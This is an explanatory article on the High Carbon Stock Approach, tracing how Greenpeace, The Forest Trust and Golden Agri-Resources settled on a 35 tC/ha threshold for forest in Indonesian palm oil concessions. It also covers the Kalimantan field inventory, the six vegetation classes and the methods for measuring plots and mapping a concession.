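# The High Carbon Stock Approach: defining which forest may not be cleared

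## Why did a promise of no deforestation need a definition of forest?

The High Carbon Stock Approach (HCSA) is a method for deciding which land in a tropical plantation concession counts as forest and must be kept, and which a company may clear and plant. The campaign group Greenpeace, the consultancy The Forest Trust and the palm oil company Golden Agri-Resources began work on it in 2010. Dozens of palm oil and pulp-and-paper companies pledged to use it in 2014, according to its first manual, *The HCS Approach Toolkit* (HCS Approach Steering Group, 2015).

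Palm oil comes from the fruit of a tropical tree, and manufacturers use it in food, cosmetics and biofuel. Indonesia and Malaysia produce nearly 85 percent of the world's supply, as Cheyns, Silva-Castañeda and Aubert (2020) note in *Missing the forest for the data?*, a sociological study of the High Carbon Stock Approach. Growers in both countries cleared a great deal of rainforest to plant oil palms. When campaigners and customers objected, companies began promising to stop deforestation. Nobody can tell whether a company has kept that promise without first knowing which land counts as forest.

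### The promise

Greenpeace's *Caught Red-Handed* (March 2010) attacked Nestlé for buying palm oil from a group that was clearing Indonesian rainforest. Two months later Nestlé told its suppliers to protect forest of "high carbon" value, a term no one had yet defined. Golden Agri-Resources (GAR), the palm oil company at the centre of the campaign, asked what the term meant.

The demand about carbon-rich forest was one of five that Nestlé set out in its new sourcing guidelines. Suppliers also had to obey local law and protect areas of High Conservation Value (HCV), an older category for places with outstanding biological, social or cultural importance. They needed the free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) of local communities, meaning that a community may accept or refuse projects on land it customarily owns, occupies or uses. Finally, they had to protect peat, a soil of half-rotted plants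 that builds up in waterlogged ground and releases its carbon when a company drains or burns it. Greenpeace put the emissions from Indonesia's damaged and burning peatlands at up to 1.8 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year.

Scott Poynton worked for The Forest Trust, which had helped Nestlé to write the guidelines. In *A short history of the High Carbon Stock concept*, Poynton (2014) recalls that GAR's representatives thought the company could already answer the first four demands. It believed that it was acting legally, had a consent process that it admitted could be better, commissioned HCV assessments before planting, and had committed itself in February 2010 to leave peat alone. It had no such procedure for the fifth demand. In *Speaking of Cooperation*, Poynton (2015) writes that the guidelines were meant to cover not only primary forest, which people have never seriously disturbed,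 but also secondary forest, which is recovering from logging, fire or farming. The guidelines did not say how far scrub had to recover before it counted as forest. When Tamandl and Sachet later presented the five demands to a palm industry meeting, in *Nestlé / TFT Sustainable Palm Oil Initiative*, their slide still had the words "discussion point" beside the fifth. By 2012 the wording had settled as "high carbon stock forests", which Nestlé (2012) used in a progress report.

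Other companies later made much the same commitments under the name NDPE: no deforestation, no development on peat and no exploitation of workers or communities.

### What grows on a concession

A concession is an area that a government licenses to a company for planting or logging. In Indonesia, a company that wants to plant oil palm on land zoned as forest must first get a decree releasing the land from that zone. It then needs a right-to-cultivate permit from the land ministry. The journalist Hans Nicholas Jong describes this permit as the last in a series of permits.

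Oil palm companies lease land much faster than they plant it. *Committed carbon emissions, deforestation, and community land conversion*, a study of part of West Kalimantan, in Indonesian Borneo, found that by 2008 oil palm leases covered about 65 percent of the region and 59 percent of its community-managed land. Companies had planted less than a tenth of the leased area. On most of a typical lease, therefore, other people were still living, farming and cutting timber, as they had often done for decades.

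One Indonesian concession was still secondary forest in 1996, according to the RSPO's *Summary of Assessments and Management Plans*. Unlicensed gold miners arrived in 1997. Large-scale logging and two rounds of fire, in 1997–98 and 2003–04, turned nearly all of it into open land, and the land cover record for 2005 shows no forest, not even young regrowth. Elsewhere the changes are slower and patchier. Dayak farmers in Kalimantan clear a plot, grow rice on it and then leave it fallow, sometimes for many years, while shrubs and trees grow back. They also keep mixed gardens of fruit trees and tall timber trees, which can look much like forest from a distance.

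The result is a mix of vegetation with few clear boundaries. *HCS Forest Study* (Dharsono, Perkasa and Maitar, 2012) describes a scale on GAR's land that runs from forest close to its original condition to newly cleared ground under grass or crops. Between the two were forest lightly disturbed by logging, forest badly disturbed by logging, young regrowth with occasional patches of older trees, and recent clearings where woody plants were starting to return. The three presenters came from GAR's main Indonesian subsidiary, from The Forest Trust and from Greenpeace.

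How much deforestation oil palm has caused depends on what counts as forest. *Carbon emissions from forest conversion by Kalimantan oil palm plantations* (2013) used satellite images to identify what had stood on the land in Kalimantan that became oil palm between 1990 and 2010. Intact forest made up 47 percent of it, logged forest 22 percent, and agroforest, a mixture of trees and crops grown by farmers, 21 percent. Deforestation therefore accounts for 47 percent of the new plantations if only intact forest counts, 69 percent if logged forest is included, and 90 percent if agroforest is too.

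Logged forest, in the middle of the range, also matters for the climate. For West Kalimantan, *Committed carbon emissions, deforestation, and community land conversion* projected carbon savings of 21 percent from protecting logged forest, compared with 9 percent from protecting intact forest alone. A promise that covered only untouched forest would therefore have missed much of the possible savings. But a good definition of forest could not have solved the whole problem, because the paper also found that a ban on planting in forest and on peat would cut emissions by only 4 percent if fires went on burning unchecked.

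### Why the existing definitions did not help

In Indonesian law, the "forest estate" is an administrative zone. *How to change legal land use classifications for sustainable palm oil* explains that, under the 1999 forestry law, it covers whatever area the forestry ministry designates. The zone can include bare ground and leave out land with trees. A company can clear dense forest without breaking any planting rule if its permits are in order. In 2025, analysts at Nusantara Atlas recorded the clearing of primary forest within a valid right-to-cultivate permit on Lingga Island, in western Indonesia. Nestlé's first demand was already compliance with the law, so the promise about forest had to require something more.

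Officials and growers often gave a different assurance, that new plantations would go only on "degraded" land. Poynton says that the Indonesian government would usually announce that it wanted another seven million hectares of oil palm, environmental groups would protest, and someone would reply that only degraded land was at stake. Most countries' laws don't clearly define degraded land. People often explained it as "logged over" or "secondary" forest, but these terms were also unclear, because loggers may have taken a few large trees or nearly all of them. A grower and a campaigner could therefore disagree about whether a recovering forest was degraded land or forest without either misusing the words.

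The most widely used scientific definition comes from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). As the OECD reproduces it in a glossary for companies, forest is land that meets three conditions:

- it spans more than 0.5 hectares;
- its trees are higher than 5 metres;
- its canopy, the share of the ground that tree crowns cover, is more than 10 percent.

Land with smaller trees also qualifies if the trees can reach those thresholds where they stand. Poynton and GAR's staff reviewed this definition and others in September 2010 and rejected them all. Poynton thought the FAO's was the worst because it would have classified most parks in Jakarta and much of Singapore as forest.

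The FAO definition excludes land that is mainly under urban or agricultural use, which presumably rules out most city parks. Its low thresholds do cause trouble on a concession, though. Land with just over 10 percent canopy cover can count as forest, and so can a field of scrub if its saplings could grow past five metres. A company that applied the definition strictly might find very little land it could plant, and a badly damaged forest would be classed the same as an untouched one. A farmer's fallow might or might not count as forest, depending on whether the mapmaker saw it as resting farmland or as regrowing trees.

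Cheyns and colleagues point out that the FAO's definition serves a different purpose, which is to let people compare countries and compile international statistics. A broad, uniform rule suits that purpose well. UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* (2025), for example, reports that the FAO's 2025 assessment put the world's forests at 4.14 billion hectares, or 32 percent of all land. More than a hundred other definitions of forest are in use, many of them shaped by the history of one country or organisation.

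High Conservation Value assessment came closest to what Nestlé needed, because plantation companies already used it on their concessions. Assessors look for six kinds of value. The first three concern nature: concentrations of rare or endangered species, large landscapes where most native species still live in natural patterns, and rare or threatened ecosystems. The fourth is a service that people critically depend on, such as protection of a water supply. The last two are places that meet a community's basic needs and places central to its cultural identity.

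A value must be outstandingly significant or critically important to count under any of the six HCV categories. An ordinary stretch of logged forest, twenty years into its recovery and with no endangered species on record, may well meet none of them. The HCS Approach Steering Group said the main reason for a new method was that many secondary forests that store carbon, shelter wildlife and supply local people were not considered HCV. Conversely, an official whom UNEP interviewed said that an area can easily rank high for conservation value but low for carbon, and still be worth protecting.

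The industry's certification scheme, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), had the same gap. It dates from 2004 and sets a voluntary standard for growers and buyers, and its members included Nestlé and several Sinar Mas companies. Its procedures for new plantings called for HCV assessments, but Poynton complained that its provisions did not protect secondary forest. Greenpeace called the standard too weak and accused members of habitually ignoring it. A buyer therefore could not rely on RSPO membership as evidence that a supplier had stopped clearing forest.

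### The three founders

Greenpeace wanted the clearing of forest and peat to stop, and it had found that pressure on famous brands worked faster than pressure on growers. It needed a definition of forest that companies could not adjust to suit their plans, and it wanted that definition to be widely adopted. Greenpeace's *Identifying High Carbon Stock (HCS) Forest for Protection* (2013) called on every company that produced or traded palm oil to commit to zero deforestation, and on the Indonesian government to change its forestry rules so that companies could conserve forest inside their concessions.

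GAR had commercial reasons to talk. It belongs to the Sinar Mas group, a conglomerate that also controls the paper producer Asia Pulp and Paper. Within a few months, Unilever, Kraft and Nestlé had stopped buying from the group or from GAR. The Unilever contract alone was worth $30 million. In 2008 GAR had told investors that it had 1.3 million hectares available for expansion, about three times what it had planted. It needed a rule that would satisfy its customers and still leave it land for expansion. It also wanted its competitors to accept the same rule, and it did not want to break Indonesian law by leaving licensed land unplanted. The company remains one of the largest in the business. Golden Agri-Resources' *Annual Report 2025* gives a planted area of 531,000 hectares, including smallholders' plots, and revenue of nearly $13 billion.

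The Forest Trust (TFT, renamed Earthworm Foundation in 2019) was a Swiss non-profit that advised companies on their supply chains. It had helped Nestlé write the guidelines and now had to assess suppliers against them, so it needed a test that ordinary field staff could carry out. Poynton writes that "no PhD level research definition would do". He also wanted a test that left room for the jobs and services plantations bring to poor regions and that the rest of the industry could accept.

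Cheyns and colleagues interviewed people on all three sides and reconstructed what the parties required of a definition. It had to work in any country and be easy and cheap for a plantation manager to use, in particular cheaper than a survey of plants and animals. It also had to be "viable", meaning that the forest it saved could survive as forest and the plantation around it could still make money. Villagers took no part in these first talks, and none of the requirements dealt with their claims to the land.

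The parties settled on a single quantity, the carbon in above-ground biomass, which is the weight of living plant matter excluding roots. The method counts only trees at least 5 centimetres thick at breast height, 1.3 metres up the trunk. A field team can measure the trunks on a sample plot and use a standard formula to convert thickness into weight. Slightly less than half of a tree's dry weight is carbon, so the team can then calculate the plot's carbon and scale it up to tonnes per hectare (tC/ha). By the formula in Dharsono and colleagues' study, a tree 30 centimetres thick holds about 0.36 tonnes of carbon, so a hundred such trees on one hectare would come to roughly 36 tC/ha.

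The founders used carbon as an easily measured proxy for the condition of a forest, not to draw up a carbon budget. They wanted to detect dense, structurally complex forest, which generally has more carbon in its trees. Greenpeace warned that the method was never rigorous enough for carbon accounting and that it greatly underestimates the total. The proxy fails on peat, because a drained swamp under thin scrub has very little carbon in its trees but an enormous store in its soil. The method therefore protects peat under a separate rule, whatever grows on it.

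With a unit of measurement chosen, the three parties still had to decide how many tonnes would qualify land as forest. They discussed this in Jakarta in November 2010 and provisionally agreed on 35.

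## Where did the 35-tonne line come from?

Poynton and GAR's staff rejected the existing definitions of forest in September 2010 and wrote their own paper, the "GAR/SMART Sustainability Leadership Road Map". (SMART is GAR's main Indonesian subsidiary.) They sent it to Greenpeace in early October. A month of exchanges led to two meetings in a Jakarta hotel, on 5 and 8 November. The detailed account of those meetings comes from Poynton, who took part in them and wrote it in 2014 to answer critics of the result.

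### The flip chart

The parties spent Monday morning on GAR's plantation business and its readiness to protect forest inside its concessions. After lunch they got stuck on where forest ended and degraded land began. Poynton wrote a large "35" on the flip chart, and the others asked what it meant.

He told them that several respected bodies were converging on a line of 35 to 40 tC/ha. The RSPO's working group on greenhouse gases was considering 35, and a climate unit reporting to Indonesia's president was looking at 35 to 40. He said that research by the conservation group Wetlands International and by independent scientists in Kalimantan pointed to the same range. Greenpeace's staff had reviewed the literature and thought the evidence sufficient. The parties agreed that the figure deserved investigation, although Poynton admits that none of them knew what a forest with 35 tC/ha looked like,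 how dense it was or whether it had big trees.

Greenpeace then asked GAR what it would do if everyone accepted a threshold of 35 tonnes and fieldwork showed that 70 percent of a concession was off limits. Would it drop the threshold and plant anyway, or leave the forest standing? The meeting adjourned so that GAR's representatives could ask their leaders. A day later, the company agreed to keep to the threshold, provided that its competitors did the same and Indonesian law allowed it.

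Neither condition held when GAR gave its answer. No competitor had yet agreed to the threshold, and everyone involved understood that Indonesian law prohibited a company from setting forest aside in this way. GAR agreed to raise the legal issue with the ministries. The condition about competitors made commercial sense, since a company that leaves most of a concession standing while its rivals clear similar land bears the cost alone. But it also made GAR's promise depend on firms that had taken no part in choosing the threshold.

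### What the supporting studies had measured

Poynton gives no titles for the research he cited in Jakarta, but the company's full field report, Golden Agri-Resources and SMART's *Laporan Penelitian Hutan Ber-Stok Karbon Tinggi* (2012), names some sources. It describes the provisional definition as subjective at first, then lists the support for it, much of which comes from measurements of oil palms rather than forest.

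The main study is *Carbon Footprint of Indonesian Palm Oil Production* (2009), by Dewi, Khasanah, Rahayu and colleagues, who worked for the World Agroforestry Centre on two estates, one in Sumatra and one in Kalimantan. They estimated the weight of palms of different ages from their height, thickness and fronds, and averaged the carbon over a 25-year planting cycle. The averages were 38.8 and 39.2 tC/ha. If the cleared vegetation held more than this, the plantation will never make up the shortfall, which the researchers call a carbon debt. To avoid one, they advised converting only shrub and grassland with less than 40 tC/ha.

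GAR's report also cites a 2009 paper by the RSPO's working group, which put the average for oil palm at 35.3 tC/ha over 25 years. The range of 35 to 40 probably came from calculations like these, since it closely matches the averages of 35.3 and about 39.

These calculations show whether a company's palms will hold as much carbon as the vegetation they replace, not where scrub becomes forest. Under the carbon-debt test, a company could clear a young natural forest holding 38 tC/ha but not a farmer's rubber garden holding 60, even though the garden is not natural forest. A line at 40 would still protect logged forest, which held 70 to 200 tonnes per hectare at the two sites, according to the environmental news report *Limit palm oil development to lands that store less than 40 tons* (Mongabay, 2009). *Aboveground carbon stocks in oil palm plantations*, by Khasanah, van Noordwijk and Ningsih,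 later extended the work to 25 plantations across Indonesia, still with the aim of finding the carbon break-even point.

One source in GAR's report, a 2000 study in Jambi, Sumatra, did measure forest. It gave about 32 tC/ha as the lower estimate for secondary forest and noted that such forest could regenerate naturally. The report also quotes an expert, de Boer, who accepted 35 tC/ha as a threshold on the understanding that surveyors counted only trees at least 5 centimetres thick. This leaves out saplings, dead wood and roots, so land measured at 35 tC/ha holds more carbon than that. GAR therefore described its threshold as deliberately conservative.

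The official backing was weaker than Poynton's list suggests. The RSPO set up a working group in November 2008 to review what was known about palm oil and greenhouse gases (Killeen and Goon, *Reports from the Technical Panels of the 2nd Greenhouse Gas Working Group*). A year later, its members failed to agree on an emissions standard because growers disputed the science, and they settled for a second working group, according to Mongabay's *Impasse over palm oil emissions at RSPO meeting* (2009). There is some corroboration of the Indonesian government's support. Greenpeace's *Giant Indonesian palm oil company announces plan to halt forest destruction* (2011) described 35 tonnes as in line with what the government's own advisers had recommended for low-carbon development. That too sounds like advice about emissions rather than about where forest begins.

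### A provisional number in a public policy

GAR announced its Forest Conservation Policy on 9 February 2011. The section on high carbon stock forest, which Poynton reproduces, committed the company to leading the investigation of the concept and promoting it across the industry. It also restated GAR's conditions from November as requests that the government pass new rules, including a process for land swaps, that the main palm oil companies take up the issue, and that civil society and local communities join in.

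The policy stated that during fieldwork in the first half of 2011 "a provisional definition of exceeding 35tC/ha will be used as HCS forest definition". It added that, after consultation with stakeholders, the figure "may change as applicable to the industry, and as a result of the fieldwork".

Public statements at the time gave the 35-tonne figure very different weight. The Forest Trust's release, *The world's second largest palm oil company announces new conservation policy* (Earthworm Foundation, 2011), referred to carbon-rich forests but did not mention the figure. Greenpeace called the threshold provisional, but also said that GAR would not develop land with more than 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare. Eco-Business' *Golden Agri adopts no deforestation policy* noted that the definition might change. Fifteen months later, Mongabay (2012) omitted that caveat and described a landmark agreement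 to spare "forests and peatlands that have more than 35 tons of carbon per hectare", wrongly extending the threshold to peat.

### The inventory in Kalimantan

The fieldwork began before the policy came out. In the week of 15 November 2010, staff from Golden Agri-Resources (GAR), The Forest Trust and Greenpeace went to Kalimantan and measured plots in forest ranging from wrecked to dense. Poynton calls this a first "look-see" with no strong scientific basis. GAR and SMART add that the team had mapped 13 concessions awaiting development and picked eight sites in one of them. The visit showed that most of the carbon was in the larger trees. Measuring stems thinner than 5 centimetres was exhausting and barely changed the carbon totals, so the team left them out from then on.

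The full inventory ran through 2011 and covered four concessions of 14,000 to 20,000 hectares each, three in West Kalimantan and one in Central Kalimantan. The team chose them partly because they were easy to reach. It measured 431 plots: 254 in Kartika Prima Cipta, 105 in Buana Adhitama, 61 in Paramitra Internusa Pratama and only 11 in Persada Graha Mandiri. Villagers' worries about compensation had delayed the work in the last two.

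Each plot was a strip 10 metres by 50, in which surveyors measured every tree at least 20 centimetres thick. In one corner, a square 10 metres by 10, they also measured the trees between 5 and 20 centimetres. A standard formula for moist tropical forest, published by the ecologist Sandra Brown in 1997, converts the diameter *D* in centimetres into the tree's dry weight in kilograms:

weight = 42.69 − 12.8 × *D* + 1.242 × *D*²

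The team took carbon as 0.47 of the weight. A strip of this size is a twentieth of a hectare, so each large tree counts twenty times in the figure per hectare. By this formula, a single tree 60 centimetres thick adds about 35 tC/ha to its plot. One large tree left standing in scrub could therefore bring a plot to the threshold by itself, so only an average over many plots is of much use.

Before averaging, the team discarded 114 plots. Of these, 85 lay in plantations, rice fields or mixed gardens, 14 were changing from forest to open land or back, 12 had undergone logging or other activity since the satellite passed over, and 3 were obscured by cloud. The remaining 317 fell into six vegetation classes. The margins in the table are 90 percent confidence limits on each average.

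| Class | Plots | Average carbon (tC/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| High density forest | 12 | 192 ± 81 |
| Medium density forest | 10 | 166 ± 51 |
| Low density forest | 64 | 107 ± 11 |
| Old scrub, later called young regenerating forest | 77 | 60 ± 7 |
| Young scrub | 63 | 27 ± 6 |
| Open land | 91 | 17 ± 6 |

The summary of the company's report gives 14 for open land, but its results table and Greenpeace's statement both give 17. The team set the boundary of high carbon stock forest between old scrub and young scrub.

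### Did the measurements confirm 35?

When GAR published the study in June 2012, Greenpeace announced that the results supported the provisional figure and drew "a very neat threshold" between forest and land too degraded to count as forest. Poynton later wrote that the threshold "isn't exactly" 35, but that the midpoint between 27 and 60 is around 35 to 40 (it is actually 43.5), which reassured him that the founders were on the right track.

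The slip matters less than it may seem, because the boundary need not be at the midpoint. Allowing for the margins, the average for young scrub is at most about 33 tC/ha and the average for old scrub is at least about 53. Any line between those figures separates the two classes equally well, so the measurements are as compatible with 45 or 50 as with 35.

Individual plots varied far more than the averages. The margins of error and plot counts imply a standard deviation of roughly 37 tC/ha within old scrub and nearly 30 within young scrub. Many old scrub plots must therefore have fallen below 35 tC/ha, and some young scrub plots above it. A company that applied the 35-tonne line hectare by hectare would produce a different map from one that protected all old scrub.

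The study did find a significant difference between old and young scrub, which scored 3.79 in a test comparing every pair of classes, above the 3.35 needed for significance. The test could not separate high from medium density forest, or young scrub from open land. Even the scrub result is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the team redrew its classes as the data came in. It started with 16 classes produced by software and found no statistical difference among them in the first concession. It then merged them into six, and eventually reclassified all the concessions by eye. In Buana Adhitama, it moved class boundaries after the field visit to fit what surveyors had seen. The tree measurements stayed the same, but classes adjusted to fit the ground will naturally look distinct when tested on the same ground. To avoid this in future work, Golden Agri-Resources and SMART suggested having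 one team classify the land and another measure it.

The size of the trees could even have justified setting the line one class higher, above old scrub. Trees thinner than 20 centimetres held about 76 percent of the carbon in young scrub and about 55 percent in old scrub, while thicker trees held most of it in all three denser classes. The founders still counted old scrub as forest because it was growing back and had a few very large trees left from the older forest. That is a reasonable judgement about what is worth saving, but it did not follow from the carbon figures.

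Poynton describes the research as peer-reviewed, locally and internationally. GAR published the report itself, and the acknowledgements list four outside experts who helped to test the method, the data and the drafts. They included Brown, whose formula the team had used, and George Kuru, a forestry consultant who had helped to develop the method. GAR concluded that the method was practical and robust for its concessions in Kalimantan, but that predicting high carbon stock forest across Indonesia would take more testing.

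### From a number to a proxy

By March 2013 the founders were playing down the number. Greenpeace explained that the line between old and young scrub depended largely on the structure and density of the vegetation. Early trials elsewhere suggested that the same six classes would work throughout the humid tropics, but with different amounts of carbon in each. A year later Poynton wrote that the carbon value "really is just a proxy" for the condition of the forest, and that classifying the land cover accurately mattered more. On this view, a patch of regenerating forest stays protected even if a survey finds 30 tC/ha in it.

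The team considered an Indonesian forestry rule that requires a logging permit where trees thicker than 30 centimetres hold more than 20 cubic metres of wood, but it had good reasons for not using timber as the proxy. A badly degraded forest with a few very large trees could exceed that limit, while dense young regrowth with few thick trees would fall short. Measuring the carbon in all trees thicker than 5 centimetres takes the regrowth into account as well.

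The name "High Carbon Stock" is misleading, however. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART acknowledged that primary rainforest near the equator can hold more than 200 tC/ha, counting roots, and that "high carbon" could therefore reasonably mean 150 tC/ha or more. They defended the lower figure by including potential carbon, meaning what a recovering forest will accumulate if people leave it alone. But their report says that young scrub might also return to forest with far more carbon if the disturbance stopped, and leaves the question to further research. Potential carbon alone therefore can't explain why young scrub falls below the line; the founders also wanted land that companies could plant.

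Other growers went on treating 35 as the rule. Poynton says opponents claimed that the number was set in concrete, that campaigners had invented it without any science to destroy the industry, and that it would end palm oil development in Africa and Indonesia. He calls this a smear campaign and dismisses the noise it produced as "a noisy mirage" created by the opponents' own publicity staff. He was describing his adversaries, some of whom had by then begun a rival study, and he says little about why the number worried them. The industry analyst Khor gave a plainer reason, calling the carbon limit a "thorny question" for whether plantation companies could use their land banks, the land they hold for future planting. Khor's report on the field study, published a week after the study came out, was titled "Carbon Stocks Study Presages Problems for Plantations".

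The growers' reading was also more reasonable than Poynton suggests. The 2011 policy had said that fieldwork might change the figure. After the fieldwork, the figure stayed at 35 tonnes, and Greenpeace said the results supported it. A grower who had not been in Jakarta could fairly conclude that the figure was no longer provisional. Growers could also easily apply a number to their own land without reading about classes of vegetation.

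GAR could not ignore these companies, because its 2010 promise had depended on them. When Dharsono and colleagues presented the findings in June 2012, nineteen months after GAR's conditional agreement, they were still asking the government for a land swap process and the main companies for support. GAR nevertheless went on to announce a forest conservation trial in Kartika Prima Cipta, the concession where surveyors had measured the most plots, according to Earthworm Foundation.

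## How does the method tell forest from scrub?

In March 2015 the HCS Approach Steering Group, a body of companies and campaign groups formed the previous August, published the first full instructions for the method. Assessors had already tried it on palm oil and pulp plantations in Indonesia, Liberia and Papua New Guinea. In the first of the method's two phases, assessors map the forest on a concession, and in the second they decide which patches the company must keep.

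The first phase has five steps. Assessors sort a satellite image into vegetation classes, place sample plots in those classes, measure the trees on the plots, estimate the average carbon in each class, and then correct the map. The Steering Group wrote the instructions for the humid tropics, especially land where forest survives in pieces among scrub and farms. It thought savannah and northern forests might get their own versions later.

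### Sorting the image

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel records how much light of several colours a small square of ground reflects. Closed forest, thin regrowth and bare soil differ in colour. They also differ in texture, because large tree crowns cast shadows that make forest look rough from above. Analysts can see these differences in more detail when the pixels are smaller. For the 2011 inventory in Kalimantan, Golden Agri-Resources and SMART used images with pixels 10 or 20 metres across, together with coarser ones from the Landsat 7 satellite. Some images were up to two years old because recent cloud-free ones were hard to get.

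Analysts commonly sort the pixels in one of three ways. In unsupervised classification, software groups pixels that look alike, and the analyst identifies the vegetation in each group. In supervised classification, the analyst first marks some areas of known vegetation, and the software assigns every other pixel to the sample it most resembles. In visual classification, a person draws the boundaries on a screen. The team in Kalimantan started with unsupervised classification and ended up using visual classification. It wrote an interpretation key so that analysts would sort images into the same six classes consistently.

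When Dharsono and colleagues presented the study in 2012, one of their diagrams still divided a concession into carbon bands: up to 15 tC/ha, 16 to 25, 26 to 35, and above 35. In the finished method, analysts instead define the classes by how the vegetation looks, and field teams then measure how much carbon each class holds.

### The six classes

The table lists the classes under their later English names. Each carbon figure is the average for one Kalimantan concession where the team had usable plots in that class.

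| Class | What grows there | Average carbon, by concession (tC/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| High density forest | Remnant forest, or old regrowth close to the original condition | 167 and 265 |
| Medium density forest | Remnant forest with more disturbance | 134 and 163, plus a single plot at 334 |
| Low density forest | Remnant forest, badly disturbed and recovering | 96 to 134 |
| Young regenerating forest | Mostly young regrowth, with occasional patches of older forest | 56 to 67 |
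| Scrub | Recently cleared land with some woody regrowth and grassy ground cover | 27 to 29 |
| Open land | Very recently cleared land under grass or crops, with few woody plants | 4 to 25 |

The first four classes are potential High Carbon Stock forest, and a company may be able to plant the land in the last two. The dividing line is therefore between young regenerating forest and scrub. The averages for these two classes vary least in the table, which is good evidence that the analysts identified the same kinds of vegetation in each concession. The averages for the denser classes vary more, partly because the team measured so few plots in high and medium density forest.

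These averages hold only for Kalimantan, however. An assessor in Liberia would use the same classes but measure the carbon afresh.

Until at least 2013 the founders called the lowest forest class "old scrub", a translation of the Indonesian *belukar tua*. By the time the toolkit came out, old scrub had been renamed "young regenerating forest" and young scrub had been renamed "scrub", though the vegetation was the same. Old scrub was already described in 2012 as mostly young regrowth forest, so the new name was arguably more accurate. It was also more convenient for a "no deforestation" policy, because a company that protects "old scrub" has to explain why scrub counts as forest.

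The classes also differ in the size of their trees. *Estimasi Stok Karbon Tinggi (SKT) di Areal Hak Guna Usaha (HGU)*, an inventory of one concession in Central Kalimantan, found three trees per hectare more than 50 centimetres thick in high density forest, two in medium, one in low and none in young regenerating forest. Trees between 30 and 50 centimetres thick numbered four or five per hectare in the three denser classes and two in young regenerating forest. There were also two per hectare on plantation and farmland, so counting trees of this size would not have distinguished that land from young regenerating forest.

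### Placing and measuring plots

Assessors can't measure every tree on 15,000 hectares, so they measure small plots and apply the results to the rest. In Kartika Prima Cipta, the first concession in the 2011 inventory, the team put a plot every 200 metres along straight lines drawn across the map. After that, it chose plots at random within each class. It planned about 25 plots in each class it expected to be near the provisional threshold of 35 tC/ha, and at least 15 in each of the others.

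The sample was not truly random, because the team could not reach some plots and could work only where villagers allowed it to. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART acknowledged that this might have biased the results, though they did not say in which direction. If people cut the most timber on accessible land, the averages are probably a little low.

On each plot the surveyors numbered every tree above the minimum size, measured its diameter at breast height, recorded the species and left a label on the trunk so that others could check the work. They photographed the plot facing north, south, east, west and upwards, and noted what kind of vegetation it seemed to be.

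The next step is to estimate a tree's dry weight from its thickness, using an allometric equation. To make the equation, researchers fell, dry and weigh a limited number of trees, then fit a curve that relates weight to thickness. They can then use the curve to estimate the weight of other trees without damaging them. Winrock International's *Allometric Equation Evaluation Guidance* warns that the relation can vary with the type of forest and with how people have used the land, so it recommends taking the felled trees from across the area where the equation will apply.

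The Kalimantan inventory used Brown's 1997 equation for moist tropical forest. The equation was based on trees from a range of places, with diameters from 5 to 148 centimetres. Many grew in East Kalimantan in forests of dipterocarps, the family of tall timber trees that dominates much of Borneo. Golden Agri-Resources and SMART thought a local equation would have been better but too expensive.

Brown's equation estimates a tree's weight from its thickness alone, so it gives a tree with light wood the same weight as a dense hardwood of the same thickness. The fast-growing species that colonise cleared land often have light wood, so the equation may overstate the carbon in young regrowth. Dharsono and colleagues recommended that later studies use equations that include each species' wood density.

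The equation also doesn't work for saplings. It is a quadratic curve with its lowest point at a thickness of about 5.2 centimetres. Below that size, the estimated weight rises as the tree gets thinner, reaching 43 kilograms at zero thickness. Even if the team had included the thin stems it left out, the equation would not have given sensible weights for them.

### One plot, worked through

Suppose a team lays out one of the strips used in Kalimantan, with the smaller square in one corner. It finds four trees between 5 and 20 centimetres thick in the square, and three thicker trees in the whole strip. One of the trees in the square is 15 centimetres thick, and Brown's equation gives it a dry weight of 42.69 − 12.8 × 15 + 1.242 × 15², or about 130 kilograms. Carbon makes up 47% of that, or 61 kilograms.

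To scale up to a full hectare, the team counts each of the three thicker trees as 20 trees and each of the four thinner ones as 100, because it measured the thinner trees on only a fifth of the strip.

| Thickness (cm) | Dry weight (kg) | Carbon (kg) | Counts | Contribution (tC/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.8 | 9.3 | 100 times | 0.93 |
| 10 | 38.9 | 18.3 | 100 times | 1.83 |
| 12 | 67.9 | 31.9 | 100 times | 3.19 |
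| 15 | 130.1 | 61.2 | 100 times | 6.12 |
| 22 | 362.2 | 170.2 | 20 times | 3.40 |
| 26 | 549.5 | 258.3 | 20 times | 5.17 |
| 35 | 1,116.1 | 524.6 | 20 times | 10.49 |
| **Total** | | | | **31.1** |

This plot holds about 31 tC/ha, a little under the provisional threshold. If the fourth tree were 18 centimetres thick instead of 15, the total would be 35.1 tC/ha, above the threshold. This small change has a large effect because the tree represents a hundred others like it.

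The result for one plot therefore moves the class average only slightly and does not decide what happens to the land around it.

### How many plots are enough?

The number of plots depends on how much the carbon varies from plot to plot. For a single class, a standard formula gives it:

*n* = (*t* × *CV* ÷ *E*)²

Here *CV* is the coefficient of variation, the spread of the plots as a percentage of their average. *E* is the acceptable margin of error, also as a percentage, and *t* is about 1.65 for 90 percent confidence. A team needs four times as many plots to halve the margin of error.

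Golden Agri-Resources and SMART used a coefficient of variation of 45 percent for the classes near the threshold when they planned the inventory in Buana Adhitama, and they cite a sampling error of 5 percent. Under the formula above, achieving that error would take about 220 plots in a single class. The team measured 105 in the whole concession. With the 25 plots per class it had first planned, the sampling error would be about 15 percent.

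A margin of 15 percent is precise enough here because it leaves a wide gap between young regenerating forest, which averages 60 tC/ha, and scrub, which averages 27 tC/ha. A company selling carbon credits would need much more precise figures, but a few dozen plots in each kind of vegetation are enough to show whether the two differ. More plots would not make the boundary on the map more accurate. To improve the boundary, assessors have to visit the places where the image is unclear.

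### Correcting the map

The HCV Resource Network's *HCV-HCSA Assessment Manual* (2017) covers these checks. It accompanied the second version of the toolkit, from May 2017, and combined the High Carbon Stock assessment with the work of the network's licensed assessors of High Conservation Value areas. Separate teams had often carried out the two assessments at different times. Before the manual appeared, companies commissioned High Carbon Stock assessments on their own. For example, PT SMART's *High Carbon Stock (HCS) Assessment* (2017) covered Agrolestari Mandiri, a concession in West Kalimantan, as part of follow-up work at 18 GAR plantation companies.

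Under the 2017 manual, assessors map the concession twice. They draw a preliminary map from satellite images during a scoping study, then visit a sample of the vegetation classes to check it. During the later full assessment, they carry out a forest inventory and use its results to finalise the map. They need the consent of local communities before the scoping visits and again before the main fieldwork. At least one member of the team must be an expert in remote sensing, and at least two must be registered High Carbon Stock practitioners.

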